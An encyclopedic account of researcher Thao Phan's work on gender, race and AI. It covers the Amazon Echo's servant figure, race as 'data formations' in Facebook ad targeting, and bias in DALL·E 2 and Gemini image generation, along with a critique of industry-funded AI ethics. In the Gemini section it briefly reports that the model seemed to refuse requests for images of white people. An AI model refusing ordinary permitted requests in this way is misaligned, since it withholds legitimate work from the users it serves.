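# Thao Phan: career and research on gender, race and artificial intelligence

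## Doctoral work and the study of voice assistants, to 2020

Thao Phan is an Australian researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make the categories of gender and race. Phan earned a doctorate at the University of Melbourne and worked at Deakin University in 2019 and 2020. According to the Australian National University (ANU), Phan then held a research fellowship at Monash University, in a national centre on automated decision-making, from May 2021 to August 2024. Phan is now a lecturer in sociology at ANU.

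Phan works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how particular people and institutions, in particular places, make scientific knowledge and technologies. An STS researcher interested in speech recognition might ask whose recorded voices the engineers used to build it, who paid for the recordings and which accents they left out. Phan says in ANU Reporter's *This ANU researcher is pulling back the curtain on Big Tech's promises* that technologies "don't just appear in the world, like a gift from the heavens".

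Feminist STS is the branch of the field concerned with whose authority counts in science and how science and technology help to make categories such as gender and race. For example, a hospital form with two boxes for sex records something about each patient and also limits the answers a patient can give.

Much of Phan's early work concerns figuration, the way people give a technology a recognisable character, such as a servant or an assistant, through design, advertising and talk. For example, an internet-connected speaker becomes a character to its buyers once it has a woman's name and a voice that answers when called. Donna Haraway, one of the best-known writers in feminist STS, uses figures of this kind to think. Phan's favourite Haraway book, according to the Liminal interview *5 Questions with Thao Phan*, features OncoMouse, a mouse genetically modified for breast cancer research and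 the first animal to be patented.

### The thesis and the Hancock Lecture

Phan's doctorate, on gender and AI, was in Media and Communications. The thesis is dated 2019, and the university awarded the degree on 10 October 2020. The university's record also lists Scott McQuire and Gilbert Caluya, each marked "ed." They were probably the supervisors, since theses have supervisors rather than editors, but the record does not confirm this.

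*Figures-in-the-making* (Phan 2019) begins by arguing that ideas about gender shape what people count as intelligence, yet research on AI seldom takes gender as its topic and at best counts gendered bodies. Many studies that claim to be about gender are really about women, and examine whether women are present, how they are represented and how systems affect their lives. Phan finds that even feminist work on AI treats gender as "the stable backdrop against which AI is enacted". The thesis's main claim is that this backdrop changes, because people who build, sell and talk about AI remake ideas of gender as they draw on them.

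It is fairly easy to show that gender shapes AI, since anyone can hear that a company has chosen a feminine voice for a household device. Showing that AI reshapes gender would also require evidence about people, for instance that years of giving orders to a feminised machine had changed what a household expects of women. In the Liminal interview, Phan described the doctorate in terms closer to the first claim, saying it concerned gender's central role "in making AI legible to users, consumers, and audiences".

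Phan gave the 2023 Hancock Lecture, a platform for early-career scholars to address the public, on 16 November 2023. The event notice, the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Artificial figures* (2023), describes a route through AI's cultural history from Alan Turing and the Turing Test to Apple's assistant Siri and the Amazon Echo. Turing belongs in a history of gender because the 1950 paper that proposed the test starts from a party game, often omitted from popular accounts, in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman by their written answers. The paper then puts a machine in the man's place.

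In the lecture, Phan also extended the thesis by asking whether encounters with AI might expose gender itself as partly artificial. One way to argue this is that a synthetic voice has no body, yet listeners readily hear it as a woman's. If a pitch, a name and a manner of speaking are enough for that, perhaps gender among humans also owes more to convention than people suppose. A sceptic could reply that listeners are applying a category they learned from human voices, so Siri shows that the cues of gender are easy to copy but not where the category came from.

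### The argument about the Amazon Echo

Amazon announced the Echo on 6 November 2014. It was a black cylinder with a speaker, microphones and a digital assistant called Alexa, which could answer spoken questions, keep shopping lists and control lights and thermostats. *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* (2019), Phan's article in the feminist STS journal *Catalyst*, examines the kind of character the device acquired, using commercials, customer reviews on Amazon and reviews by technology commentators.

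Phan argues that Alexa is modelled on the domestic servant, and observes that most readings of gender in digital assistants focus on the housewife instead. Both do housework, but a housewife belongs to the family and works unpaid, while a servant comes from outside it and takes orders from its members. Treating Alexa as a servant therefore brings class into the analysis and, in the United States, race as well.

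Phan then argues that the relation between user and device mimics that between master and servant in American homes of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Echo reproduces an idealised image of that relation, in which the servant is always available and never shows fatigue or resentment. The servants in those homes were very often immigrants or Black women, and they worked long hours for low pay.

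The parallel fails here, and the article takes its title from this difference. Alexa's voice and manner suggest an educated, white, native speaker of English. Phan calls this an aesthetic coding and objects that it separates domestic service from its history and politics. A buyer can enjoy having a servant without being reminded of who used to do the work, or on what terms.

Phan's final argument in the article is that the servant figure misrepresents the direction of power. It puts the user in charge, yet the Echo's microphones are always ready for a command, and by default Amazon kept recordings of what users said to it. Phan argues that this misrepresentation makes it harder to contend with surveillance and with digital labour, the unpaid activity from which a platform draws value. Phan later told *ANU Reporter* more bluntly that smart speakers are "corporate microphones" and that, while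 they seem to work for their owners, "you're working for them supplying an endless amount of personal data".

Amazon's launch video for the Echo is a good test of the argument. It runs for over three minutes and follows an American family that has just received the device. According to afaqs!'s *Viral Now*, the father unpacks it and asks what it can do. The family then asks it many questions, about rock music, the height of Mount Everest and the date, and has it add wrapping paper to the shopping list. *With Amazon's Echo, you are never alone* (2014), a New York Times blog post, describes further scenes. When the son asks how to spell "cantaloupe", the father does not know, so they ask the Echo. The father insists that it is Saturday, and the Echo tells him it is Thursday and time to get up. Near the end, the daughter says approvingly that the device has "really become part of the family".

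Several details in the video fit Phan's argument. Every exchange starts with a summons by name, anyone in the house may give an order, and the Echo gets nothing in return. The daughter's compliment fits too, since employers have long said the same of live-in maids and nannies. But other scenes suggest a wife and mother. The Echo gets a father out of bed and helps a boy with his spelling, as mothers do in many television comedies. It also contradicts its owner about the day of the week, which would be presumptuous in a servant. The video supports the view that Amazon presented the Echo as domestic help in a feminine voice, but it does not by itself show that the role was a servant's rather than a wife's.

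Customer reviews can complicate the reading of Alexa as a servant just as much. The science fiction author E. M. Foner professes love for Alexa in a review that GeekWire reprinted in its *Outrageous Amazon Review of the Week*. Foner writes that Alexa sometimes misunderstands him, but friends assure him that this is a normal part of marriage, and they envy him because his Alexa never spends money without checking first. The joke depends on imagining Alexa as a wife who asks permission. One comic review among thousands is little evidence of how common this fantasy is, but it shows a customer moving between treating Alexa as a spouse and as a subordinate within a few lines.

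### What the advertisements can and cannot establish

Commercials are strong evidence of how a company wants buyers to understand a product. They are weaker evidence of how it was designed, because the people who write the advertisements and the people who build the voice may have different instructions. They are weaker still as evidence of how people use the product at home. Customer reviews add users' own accounts, but only from those who chose to write one.

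Amazon's own guidelines strongly support Phan's view that the company gave Alexa a deliberate character. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), a study of how designers and users attribute gender and humanity to assistants, quotes the company's line that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona". Amazon adds that it does not personify Alexa as having a body or a gender, although the quoted line uses "she". When the researchers asked Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant about their gender in April 2021, all three denied having one. The guidelines don't establish whether Alexa's character is a servant, or whether listeners hear it as white. Researchers could test the second point directly by playing the voice to people from different backgrounds and asking them to describe the speaker.

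Phan has since described the limits of this method. In the Liminal interview, Phan calls the work an analysis of the "front end", meaning the interface, marketing and reviews, where the tools of cultural and media studies apply. The "back end" is the statistical model that turns speech into text. A person who hears "cat" thinks of a furry animal, or perhaps a musical, while the model uses only the word's sounds, its likely place in a sentence and its frequency in the training data. Phan admits having underestimated how different the two kinds of analysis are. A close reading of commercials cannot explain, for example, why a speech recogniser fails on some accents.

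In *The Smart Wife* (2020), Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy argue instead that the main prototype for these devices is the 1950s housewife, whom the Social Science Research Council describes in its account of the book as white, middle class and nurturing. This reading has a clear advantage over Phan's because it directly explains the white-sounding voice, which designers would have copied along with the housewife. If they copied a servant, the voice needs a further explanation, which Phan finds in the erasure of servants' history.

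Phan's answer to the mismatch is that a representation need not match "real" conditions, a caveat that Lingel and Crawford (2020) quote. This is a fair point about advertising, which idealises what it shows. It also makes the servant thesis hard to refute, because even the differences between Alexa and historical servants count in its favour, as evidence of concealment. The thesis is stronger on the structure of the relationship. When a family buys an Echo, everyone in the household gives the device orders, including any housewife. The device was in about 5.1 million American homes by 2017, when *Make Room for Alexa*, an essay on its advertisements, found men treating Alexa as a concierge and women using it in the kitchen. In the kitchen scene, the housewife is the customer and Alexa is her help. The essay also notes comments in which women describe Alexa as a companion or friend, which fits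 neither the servant nor the housewife model especially well.

Lingel and Crawford propose another figure, the secretary, and connect it with the spread of workplace surveillance and the automation of administrative labour. An assistant that books appointments and takes dictation looks more like office staff than a maid. Probably no single figure describes everything Alexa does, and Phan's argument is strongest for the Echo as Amazon first sold it, as a device for the home.

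The work closest to Phan's article is a 2020 essay by the communication scholar Taylor C. Moran, which the National Communication Association's *Alexa and the White Femininity of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises. Moran analyses Amazon's February 2018 Super Bowl commercial, in which Alexa falls ill and celebrities stand in. The chef Gordon Ramsay berates a man who wants a recipe. The actress Rebel Wilson, asked to set the mood at a party, talks suggestively from a bubble bath about the Australian bush. The rapper Cardi B, asked how far away Mars is, asks how she is supposed to know. Moran argues that each failure defines Alexa by contrast as knowledgeable but servile, feminine but not sexual, American and white.

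The commercial is in one respect better evidence of racial coding than a single voice could be, because it sets up the comparisons itself. But the celebrities differ from Alexa in many ways at once. Ramsay is rude, Cardi B has no interest in the question, and the joke would still work if viewers noticed only that famous people make terrible assistants. Moran and Phan agree that a reassuring white feminine voice makes it easier to live with a microphone that is always on. Moran puts more weight on the authority such a voice carries and on the exploited workers who build the machines, while Phan emphasizes the servants whose history the voice obscures.

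Like Phan, Schiller and McMahon (2019) argue in *Alexa, Alert Me When the Revolution Comes* that home assistants hide and reproduce the gendered and racialised side of housework. But they add that the devices also make this work visible as labour, because a household notices a chore when it hands it to a machine. Nakamura (2026), in *The Inattention Economy*, ties Siri and Alexa to the paid and unpaid service work of women of colour, a connection that Phan argues the white-sounding voice suppresses.

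Phan's claim that the servant figure obscures surveillance is less well supported. Some viewers of the launch video were appalled, and commentators immediately asked how the Echo ever switched off. In *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, Atalaia and Gunderson (2025) trace extensive unease about how much the assistant senses and who is in control. The figure evidently doesn't stop people from noticing the surveillance. This is still consistent with a weaker version of Phan's claim, that the figure makes the worry easier to set aside. Testing that version would require evidence from buyers who had the worry and bought the device anyway.

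Users can now give Alexa a different voice, which they could not do in 2019. But masculine voices have proved less popular, as the literary scholar Lai-Tze Fan notes in the University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?*

### Deakin, AusSTS and the table of elements

In late 2017, while finishing the doctorate, Phan and Barbara Bok led a small team of postgraduates and junior researchers that set up what became the Australasian Science and Technology Studies Network (AusSTS). According to STS Infrastructures' *STS at Deakin University*, it grew into an annual workshop with related events, under Deakin's Science and Society Network, and in 2021 it won an infrastructure award from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), the field's international association. In a keynote conversation reported by 4S, Phan described Australasian STS as a network rather than a field with clear borders.

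Phan is president of AusSTS, and ANU's *Australasian Science and Technology Studies Network (AusSTS)* record dates Phan's current role there from 2025. In *Applications now open for AusSTS Awards & Prizes*, Phan (2026) announced a first annual prize for the best paper by a junior scholar and a conference in Wellington in November 2026.

The Deakin post was a research fellowship at the Alfred Deakin Institute for Citizenship and Globalisation. The programme of a 2019 conference in New Orleans lists Phan under Deakin, and Liquid Architecture's *Thao Phan*, a biographical note for an event on 2 October 2020, lists the fellowship as Phan's position.

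Phan's main editorial project of these years, which was unrelated to AI, began with the Anthropocene Campus Melbourne, a four-day event in September 2018 on the age in which human activity has transformed the planet. Phan, the anthropologist Timothy Neale and the STS scholar Courtney Addison chose "the elemental" as its theme. An online essay series followed, the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *An Anthropogenic Table of Elements*. In its introduction, the editors criticise the periodic table for presenting substances as separate and universal. Drawing on the historian of science Michelle Murphy, they argue that regulators inherit this habit when they deal with toxic chemicals one at a time, and so miss how the chemicals react with living things and with each other. The series proposes other "elements" for the present, including cement, seeds, mould and the industrial compounds known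 as PFAS, and describes each through its place and history. For the New Orleans conference, Addison, Neale and Phan (2019) turned the idea into an actual dining table, where guests could sit and argue over what belonged on the chart.

In both the thesis and this project, Phan is suspicious of categories that appear to be natural. The project is more persuasive as a criticism of regulation than as a rival to chemistry, and the editors call their stance towards the chemical sciences ironic. The University of Toronto Press published the book version, *An Anthropogenic Table of Elements* (Neale, Addison and Phan, 2022), in October 2022. Phan co-wrote the introduction and contributed the closing chapter, "Elements-to-Come". The chapter on lithium is by Scott Wark, a media theorist with whom Phan had by then begun to write about race and data.

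## Monash and the work with Scott Wark on race and data, from 2021

In May 2021, Phan began a fellowship at Monash with the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which spans several universities. Phan also belonged to Monash's Emerging Technologies Research Lab. The job included developing creative methods for studying the future of automated transport. Alongside this work, Phan wrote about how computer systems sort people by race, at first mostly with Scott Wark.

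Wark has a doctorate from the University of Warwick and studies internet memes as well as race, according to his biographical note from the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona. When he and Phan began publishing together, he was a research fellow on "People Like You", a project on personalisation that the Wellcome Trust funded from 2018 to 2022. He later became a lecturer at the University of Kent. Phan told Liminal that both of them come from media studies and so spend "an inordinate amount of time fixating on the idea of mediation", meaning how a medium changes what passes through it. In their joint work, they apply this idea to race, asking what happens to the category when software does the sorting that people used to do by eye.

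### From the front end to the back end

An art project led Phan from studying the front end of AI systems, the subject of the Echo article, to studying the statistical models at the back end. James Parker, Joel Stern and Sean Dockray run Machine Listening, a programme of the arts organisation Liquid Architecture about devices that listen to people. They invited Phan to experiment with a tool they had built and called a word processor. It transcribes recordings by automatic speech recognition, and a user can then search the transcript for a word, play every instance of it and recombine the fragments. The public version of *Word Processor v1* comes loaded with recordings of technologists and companies talking about speech recognition.

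In Phan's example, a speech recogniser treats the word "cat" only as sounds and probabilities, and judges from its position in the sentence that it is probably a noun. This simplifies how modern recognisers work, since they learn their own features from recordings and need not have a separate category for nouns.

Methods for reading images and meanings fail at this level because they depend on someone to whom a sign means something. A critic can interpret an advertisement that mocks a migrant's accent, but there is no joke or stereotype to interpret when a speech recogniser writes "cut" after the same migrant says "cat". The error comes from the recordings that engineers trained it on and the scores it gave to each candidate word. Phan says the two ends work through "completely different ontological regimes", roughly meaning that different kinds of things exist in each. Cultural analysis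 can still examine why engineers chose those recordings.

Phan turned the experiment into a lecture-performance, *Listening to Misrecognition* (Phan, 2022), which applied the word processor to public archives and recordings from Phan's own life. Phan presented it first online on 18 January 2022, then live at the Australian Centre for Contemporary Art in February 2023. Hawkins and Dela Cruz (2022, *Listening to Misrecognition*) describe four parts, each about the difficulty of arguing against a system that keeps shifting out of view. The piece let an audience hear recognition errors rather than measuring how often the software fails on one accent compared with another.

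### Racial formations as data formations

Phan and Wark set out the theory behind this work in *Racial formations as data formations* (2021), a five-page commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They begin with a controversial claim by the British cultural theorist Paul Gilroy, who argued in the 1990s that new ways of imaging the body should allow people to give up the idea of race. Earlier science had looked for race in skin, skulls and blood, but medical scanners show the body at a much smaller scale, where the supposed racial differences disappear.

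Phan and Wark do not necessarily endorse the conclusion. In their summary of the commentary, they observe that "old forms of racism have an unfortunate habit of persisting". A landlord can accept everything the scanner shows and still turn away a Black tenant. They take from Gilroy the premise that race is an effect of the techniques people use to represent it. If that is right, a new technique may produce another version of race rather than abolish it.

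The older version depends on sight. Phan cites the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who described how the gaze of others fixes a person in a race by the colour of their skin. Large-scale data processing works on records rather than appearance, at a scale nobody can inspect, so Phan and Wark call it post-visual. They argue that race then arises as a by-product of sorting behavioural data, without anyone being asked their race, and they call the resulting racial groupings "data formations". The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant had earlier used "racial formation" for the social and political process that makes and remakes racial categories.

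Suppose a platform in an Australian city has 100,000 users and neither asks about their race nor records it. It does record the language each phone runs in, the suburb it usually connects from and the pages its owner likes. Software compares these records and finds a cluster of 1,000 similar users, whose phones run in Vietnamese, who live in a handful of suburbs and who follow the same singers and restaurants. An advertiser can then offer a flat for rent to everyone except this cluster. If 1,500 of the platform's users have a Vietnamese background and 900 of them are in the cluster, the exclusion hides the flat from 60% of the Vietnamese users and about 0.1% of everyone else.

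The other 100 people in the cluster also matter to the theory, because the platform treats them exactly like the 900 even though they may be spouses, neighbours or students of the language. Another 600 people with a Vietnamese background are not excluded, because they use English and live elsewhere. Membership of the cluster depends on behaviour, so it can change when somebody moves to another suburb. Nobody in the cluster knows it exists, which makes the exclusion hard to object to or organise around. Phan told Liminal that governments do something similar when agencies use language, search terms and social networks to judge how foreign or threatening a person is.

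In *Personalisation in the Expanded Field*, Wark (2022) draws the policy lesson that a system can produce unequal outcomes even from "otherwise-neutral data". He is replying to the many researchers who blame data collected in unequal circumstances. The example only partly supports him. A phone's language setting is neutral enough, but a suburb works as a proxy (a recorded trait that stands in for an unrecorded one) only because people of one background already live close together, perhaps because of cheap rents or earlier discrimination. The software makes this pattern usable but did not create it on its own.

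### Ethnic affinity on Facebook

*What personalisation can do for you!* (Phan and Wark, 2021), a much longer companion to the commentary published in the journal *Culture Machine*, examines a real case. Facebook offered advertisers in the United States three "ethnic affinity" categories: African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. It inferred these from what users did on the platform. A spokesperson said that people in the African American category were not necessarily Black, but that "they like African-American content".

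In 2016 Julie Angwin and Terry Parris Jr., journalists at ProPublica, showed that an advertiser could buy an ad aimed at house hunters and exclude all three groups. They called this a blatant violation of federal anti-discrimination law. Phan and Wark argue that it shows a category can function as race whatever its owner calls it. They borrow this approach from the media scholar Wendy Chun, who proposed asking what race does instead of what it is.

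The essay is more broadly a critique of personalisation, which Phan and Wark argue never really reaches an individual. A platform knows too little about any one person, so it fills the gaps with data from people who seem similar. Even a "personal" advertisement therefore depends on first placing you in a group. If others who share your habits clicked on something, you may click on it too.

Phan and Wark conclude from this that discrimination is the "very condition of possibility" of personalisation. They are open about using the word in two senses, telling things apart and segregating people, but they move too quickly between them. A shop that shows large shoes to people with large feet discriminates in the first sense and harms nobody. The housing ad shows that advertisers could use Facebook's categories to segregate, but not that all sorting by likeness is racial. Phan and Wark come closer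 to showing this when they discuss a lawsuit by the US housing department and critics who said Facebook's own delivery system discriminated even when an advertiser had not requested it. They report this allegation without testing it.

Their other main example is the marketing of the 2015 film *Straight Outta Compton*, about the hip hop group N.W.A. Universal used the affinity categories to show different trailers to different audiences. Phan and Wark find that one trailer presents the group as dangerous men, while the one for African Americans presents them as artists living under threat, with references to police brutality. Their reading of how the same film can be marketed with two pictures of Black life is persuasive, but some of the differences may arise because the second trailer is the "red band" version, for adult viewers. That alone could explain why the group's best-known obscenity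 about the police appears only there.

The essay cites research led by Till Speicher, which found that 98% of users whom Facebook listed as interested in one Spanish-language news source also had the Hispanic affinity label. An advertiser without access to the label could therefore use interest in the news source as a proxy, to reach or exclude an audience in which almost everyone had the label. The figure does not show what share of all labelled users follow that source, so an exclusion based on it might miss most of them. Both labels are Facebook's own, so the overlap between them cannot show how well either matches people's ancestry or identity.

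Facebook withdrew its targeting options in stages. In late 2016 it said it would disable the affinity categories for housing, employment and credit ads, and soon afterwards renamed them "multicultural affinity". ProPublica placed another discriminatory housing ad in November 2017. Facebook removed 5,000 targeting categories in 2018, and under a 2019 settlement stopped advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. In August 2020 it announced the end of the affinity categories altogether, but encouraged advertisers to use "language or culture" instead. Phan and Wark argue that the category's death "has been greatly exaggerated", and quote this advice as evidence.

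After the essay appeared, Facebook's parent company, Meta (2021), went further, announcing that from 19 January 2022 it would remove detailed targeting options that refer to causes, organisations or public figures connected with race or ethnicity, religion, health, political affiliation or sexual orientation. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) confirmed that Meta had removed "Hispanic culture" but found that advertisers could still use other obvious proxies for race.

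Advertisers can still select people by age and gender, and a feature Meta introduced in October 2026 lets outside advertising platforms vary both within one campaign (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences*). In August 2026, Meta also added exclusion audiences. According to Hutchinson (2026, *Meta adds dedicated ad exclusion audiences*), these help brands avoid people who do not want their promotions or whom they may not legally target. Neither purpose concerns race, but ProPublica's housing ad also worked by exclusion, and any exclusion list could contain a proxy for race.

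In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Science & technology studies scholar Dr Thao Phan wins 2025 Max Crawford Medal*, Phan still makes the larger claim that Facebook infers users' race without asking for it and delivers ads accordingly. The affinity labels were good evidence for this until Facebook removed them. An outsider would now have to show it from which users receive which ads. Phan later joined funded studies of such targeting in Australia.

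### Does sorting make race?

Phan and Wark's commentary is a short theoretical argument with no measurements, so it does not show how often platforms form clusters of this kind, how closely the clusters follow existing racial groups or how long they last. These questions are harder to answer when a platform does not record race, because an auditor has nothing to compare the clusters with. *Situating Questions of Data, Power and Racial Formation* (Shelby and Henne, 2022), the editorial for the journal's special theme, allows that anti-racist movements can also use data.

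The theory has a difficulty even without numbers. If a cluster closely matches an existing group, as in the Vietnamese example, it looks like the old category derived in a new way. If it matches no such group, it is unclear why anyone should call it racial. Chun's approach gives Phan and Wark a possible answer, which is that a grouping is racial when people use it as they have used race, to deny someone a home or justify surveillance. This works well for the affinity categories, whose names came from American racial vocabulary, but it is less convincing for an unnamed cluster of people who share a bus route and a taste in music, however unfairly a company treats them.

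Visible race still matters. Police officers still see the people they stop, and face recognition systems have made more errors on darker-skinned faces. Phan and Wark accept that big data can also represent race visually, as in face recognition, so "post-visual" is best understood as an addition to the older way of seeing race.

Camille Crichlow's *Scaling Up, Scaling Down* applies the idea of data formations to predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will occur. One program, HunchLab, used the density of takeaway restaurants, schools, bus stops and bars, along with the weather, to mark out zones for patrol. The inputs did not include race, yet the zones tend to fall on neighbourhoods where police already concentrate on Black residents. Officers sent there record more crime, which raises the next forecast for the same streets.

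Crichlow's case extends the theory from advertising to the power to stop and arrest. The case also changes the theory, because a patrol zone is a group of streets, and an officer who arrives there chooses whom to stop largely by sight. Crichlow recognises this in a discussion of *2015*, a 21-minute video by American Artist shot from the viewpoint of a police car that scans the faces of passers-by as it drives to a forecast location. Crichlow leaves open whether the new groupings should be called race.

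### Generated images and white paranoia

Phan next applied the argument about the back end to image generators, in work with Fabian Offert of the University of California, Santa Barbara. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) first circulated in October 2022, when Phan was at Monash, and appeared in a journal two years later. It is about DALL·E 2, a model OpenAI released in April 2022 that makes pictures from written prompts. One group of researchers found that for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", DALL·E 2 produced people who looked white and male 97% of the time.

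On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse. The same day a Twitter user, Andy Baio, entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts without telling the user, and that the model had drawn them on the signs because his sentence was unfinished. In the published version of *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) sum up the episode by saying that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". DALL·E 2's successor, DALL·E 3, made these additions openly.

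Offert and Phan explain why the model was so hard to fix by describing CLIP, the part of DALL·E 2 that connects words with pictures. CLIP learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts. It turns each image into a list of 512 numbers that work like coordinates, placing a photograph of a tomato near other tomatoes and near the word. Phan reuses the "cat" example to show that the system has statistical links between pixels and the letters but no human concept of a cat. It has no human concept of race either, yet whiteness emerges as the default appearance of a person. Offert and Phan call this a "machinic concept" and argue that critics should study the model instead of blaming every failure on a shortage of diverse photographs.

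They are right that the model's design matters and that a dataset of this size is very hard to inspect by hand. But they themselves attribute the whiteness to Western visual culture and the online archives, such as Flickr and stock image sites, that supplied the training pictures. On that explanation, the data is responsible for much of it. Researchers could separate the effects of design and data by training the same model on a different mix of pictures and seeing whether the default changes.

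In early 2024, three weeks after Google's Gemini began producing images, users on X complained that its pictures showed America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 almost entirely as Black, Asian or otherwise not white. Google suspended the feature. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan suggests that Google was probably making hidden additions to prompts, as OpenAI had, but says this was not certain. Phan calls such fixes "brittle". An instruction to vary people's appearance may suit a picture of a lawyer, but a picture of a German army unit from 1943 needs an exception that nobody had written.

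The essay is mainly about the reaction from conservative commentators, who treated the pictures as proof that a "woke" agenda had taken over Google and was discriminating against white people. Phan calls this "paranoid whiteness". It resembles the fear that immigrants will replace a white population, with the company in place of the nation, and those who hold it see evidence of their victimhood in images that everyone knows to be fake. Phan adds that the imagined erasure of white people drew attention away from real attacks on racialised and marginalised workers in AI companies.

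Posts collected by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, support this reading for the far right. One user shared Gemini's pictures of a South Asian woman and a Black man as pope, and the image soon appeared on the message board 4chan with a caption beginning "IT'S OVER!". Other posters described generative AI as a tool that Jews and a liberal elite use to eradicate the white race.

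The diagnosis applies less well to people who said only that the product was broken. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* reported that Gemini also seemed to resist requests for images of white people altogether, and Google apologised for inaccuracies in its historical images. Phan contrasts a "woke conspiracy" with a brittle technical fix, but if Google was altering prompts, someone there had decided to make the images more diverse. The critics could be right that Google made that decision but wrong that it was a plot against white people.

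Offert and Phan criticize the pictures as an "undercorrection", rather than an overcorrection as many commentators did, because the pictures depict a past without the racial exclusion that made the fix necessary. A Black soldier in a Wehrmacht uniform, for example, makes the Nazi army look racially inclusive.

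## The critique of industry-funded AI ethics with Jake Goldenfein and others, 2021–2022

While writing with Wark about race, Phan began to study professional critics of AI, a group that includes Phan. The main collaborators were Jake Goldenfein, a law and technology scholar at the University of Melbourne who later studied drone trials with Phan; Monique Mann, a criminologist; and Declan Kuch, an STS scholar at Western Sydney University. They asked who pays for research on the ethics of AI and how that funding affects the researchers.

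The four published an article, "Economies of Virtue: The Circulation of 'Ethics' in Big Tech", online in the journal *Science as Culture* in November 2021. They then edited an anthology, *Economies of Virtue: The Circulation of 'Ethics' in AI* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), which the University of Melbourne's repository holds under the article's title. Phan chaired the anthology's launch in April 2023, according to Melbourne Law School's *Book Launch and Celebration*.

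### How ethics became something to buy

The editors use "economy of virtue" to mean the network of companies, universities and civil society groups that produce and exchange ethics as something of value. Their history of it starts with public criticism. In 2013 *The Economist* predicted a "tech-lash" against Silicon Valley, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published a study of racial discrimination in online advertising. Other researchers and journalists showed that machine-learning systems were repeating the discrimination in their training data. A workshop on fairness in machine learning met in 2014, and a larger conference, now called FAccT, followed in 2018.

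Companies responded by setting up ethics boards, hiring ethicists, sponsoring conferences and paying for university research. Parviainen (2024), in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, gives some of the sums. Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical research. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a new centre on AI ethics. At the 2023 FAccT conference, a company could pay $75,000 to be thanked in the opening and closing remarks and have its logo displayed at the venue.

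In return, companies gain a legitimacy that they can't easily produce themselves. People are rarely persuaded when a company calls its own product fair, but they may believe a professor at a public university. In Parviainen's summary of the article, universities supply this virtue and technology companies buy it. The virtue is worth buying because the professor is independent, so a company has good reason not to dictate the findings.

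Universities need the money, which the editors blame on the withdrawal of public funding. They note that Australia's most prestigious grant for early-career researchers goes to about 17% of applicants. Critics of the industry then depend on it for salaries and events. Phan and colleagues also quote a stronger criticism from the philosopher Lily Hu, whose essay appeared in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). In Hu's view, ethics institutions are "parasitic on the continual moral failures" of the industry, since each new scandal gives them work.

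The editors see this arrangement as contradictory because ethics can pass freely between companies and universities only while it has little effect on business. Their example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google fired her in December 2020, when she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models, but described her departure as a resignation. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) calls it perhaps the highest-profile case of a company firing someone who led its ethics work. The case shows what one company would not tolerate, but it is weaker evidence that industry-funded ethics usually changes little, because a company that quietly altered a product on its ethicists' advice would not make the news.

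Many critics call the whole practice ethics washing. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes this as promoting ethics research and talk "to defuse criticism and government regulation without committing to ethical behavior". The charge implies bad faith, which the economy of virtue does not require. A sincere manager can fund an honest researcher to do good work, and the company still gains a reputation that it can use to argue against regulation. The editors accept that industry money has "enabled a great deal of high quality, independent scholarship". Because their theory allows for good research, it is more plausible than the charge of ethics washing, but it is harder to test, since both good and bad research can count as evidence for it.

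### The anthology and its editors

The anthology has three sections. In "Subjects", researchers describe their experience of industry money. "Sites" covers ethics in particular fields, and "Action" consists of two interviews about resisting the industry's influence.

The editors apply the argument to themselves. Their project began with an A$9,000 grant from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, which paid for a workshop at Deakin in July 2021. They say their universities expected them to attract funding, and they had realised AI ethics was "eminently fundable". The money covered catering and copyediting, but they valued it most for its prestige, which let them ask other people to work on the project unpaid. ADM+S, the centre behind Phan's Monash fellowship, later supported the book. The book's funding statement lists no technology company, so the editors' case suggests that a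 topic's popularity can influence what researchers study even when the industry isn't paying them.

The contributors reviewed one another's chapters. The editors preferred this to anonymous refereeing and describe it as an exercise in solidarity. It probably suited authors with awkward stories to tell about their employers, but it also meant that the reviewers already shared the book's concerns.

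Corinne Cath and Os Keyes wrote the opening chapter about their time as doctoral students. Cath began a PhD in 2016 and joined research projects for large social media companies. When Cath suggested discussing the companies' reliance on collecting personal data, senior academics objected before any company could. They said nothing in the grants prevented it, but a company would never give up its "golden goose". Cath concludes that "no strings attached" was true only in the narrowest sense, because companies choose researchers whose criticism they can tolerate. The senior academics may have wanted to make recommendations that a client might adopt, but the projects still did not examine the business model.

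Keyes had more freedom. In 2019 Microsoft awarded Keyes, who wants to see facial recognition abolished, a fellowship that paid three years' tuition and salary and let Keyes choose what to research. Keyes then testified to Washington state's legislature that facial recognition needed regulation. Microsoft opposed this, arguing partly that it could deal with bias itself by involving experts from marginalised communities, "people like me" as Keyes puts it. The story is the anthology's clearest illustration of the economy of virtue, because Microsoft could benefit from funding a critic without changing anything the critic wrote. But Microsoft's lawyer did not know who Keyes was, so whether the fellowship helped the company's case is open to interpretation.

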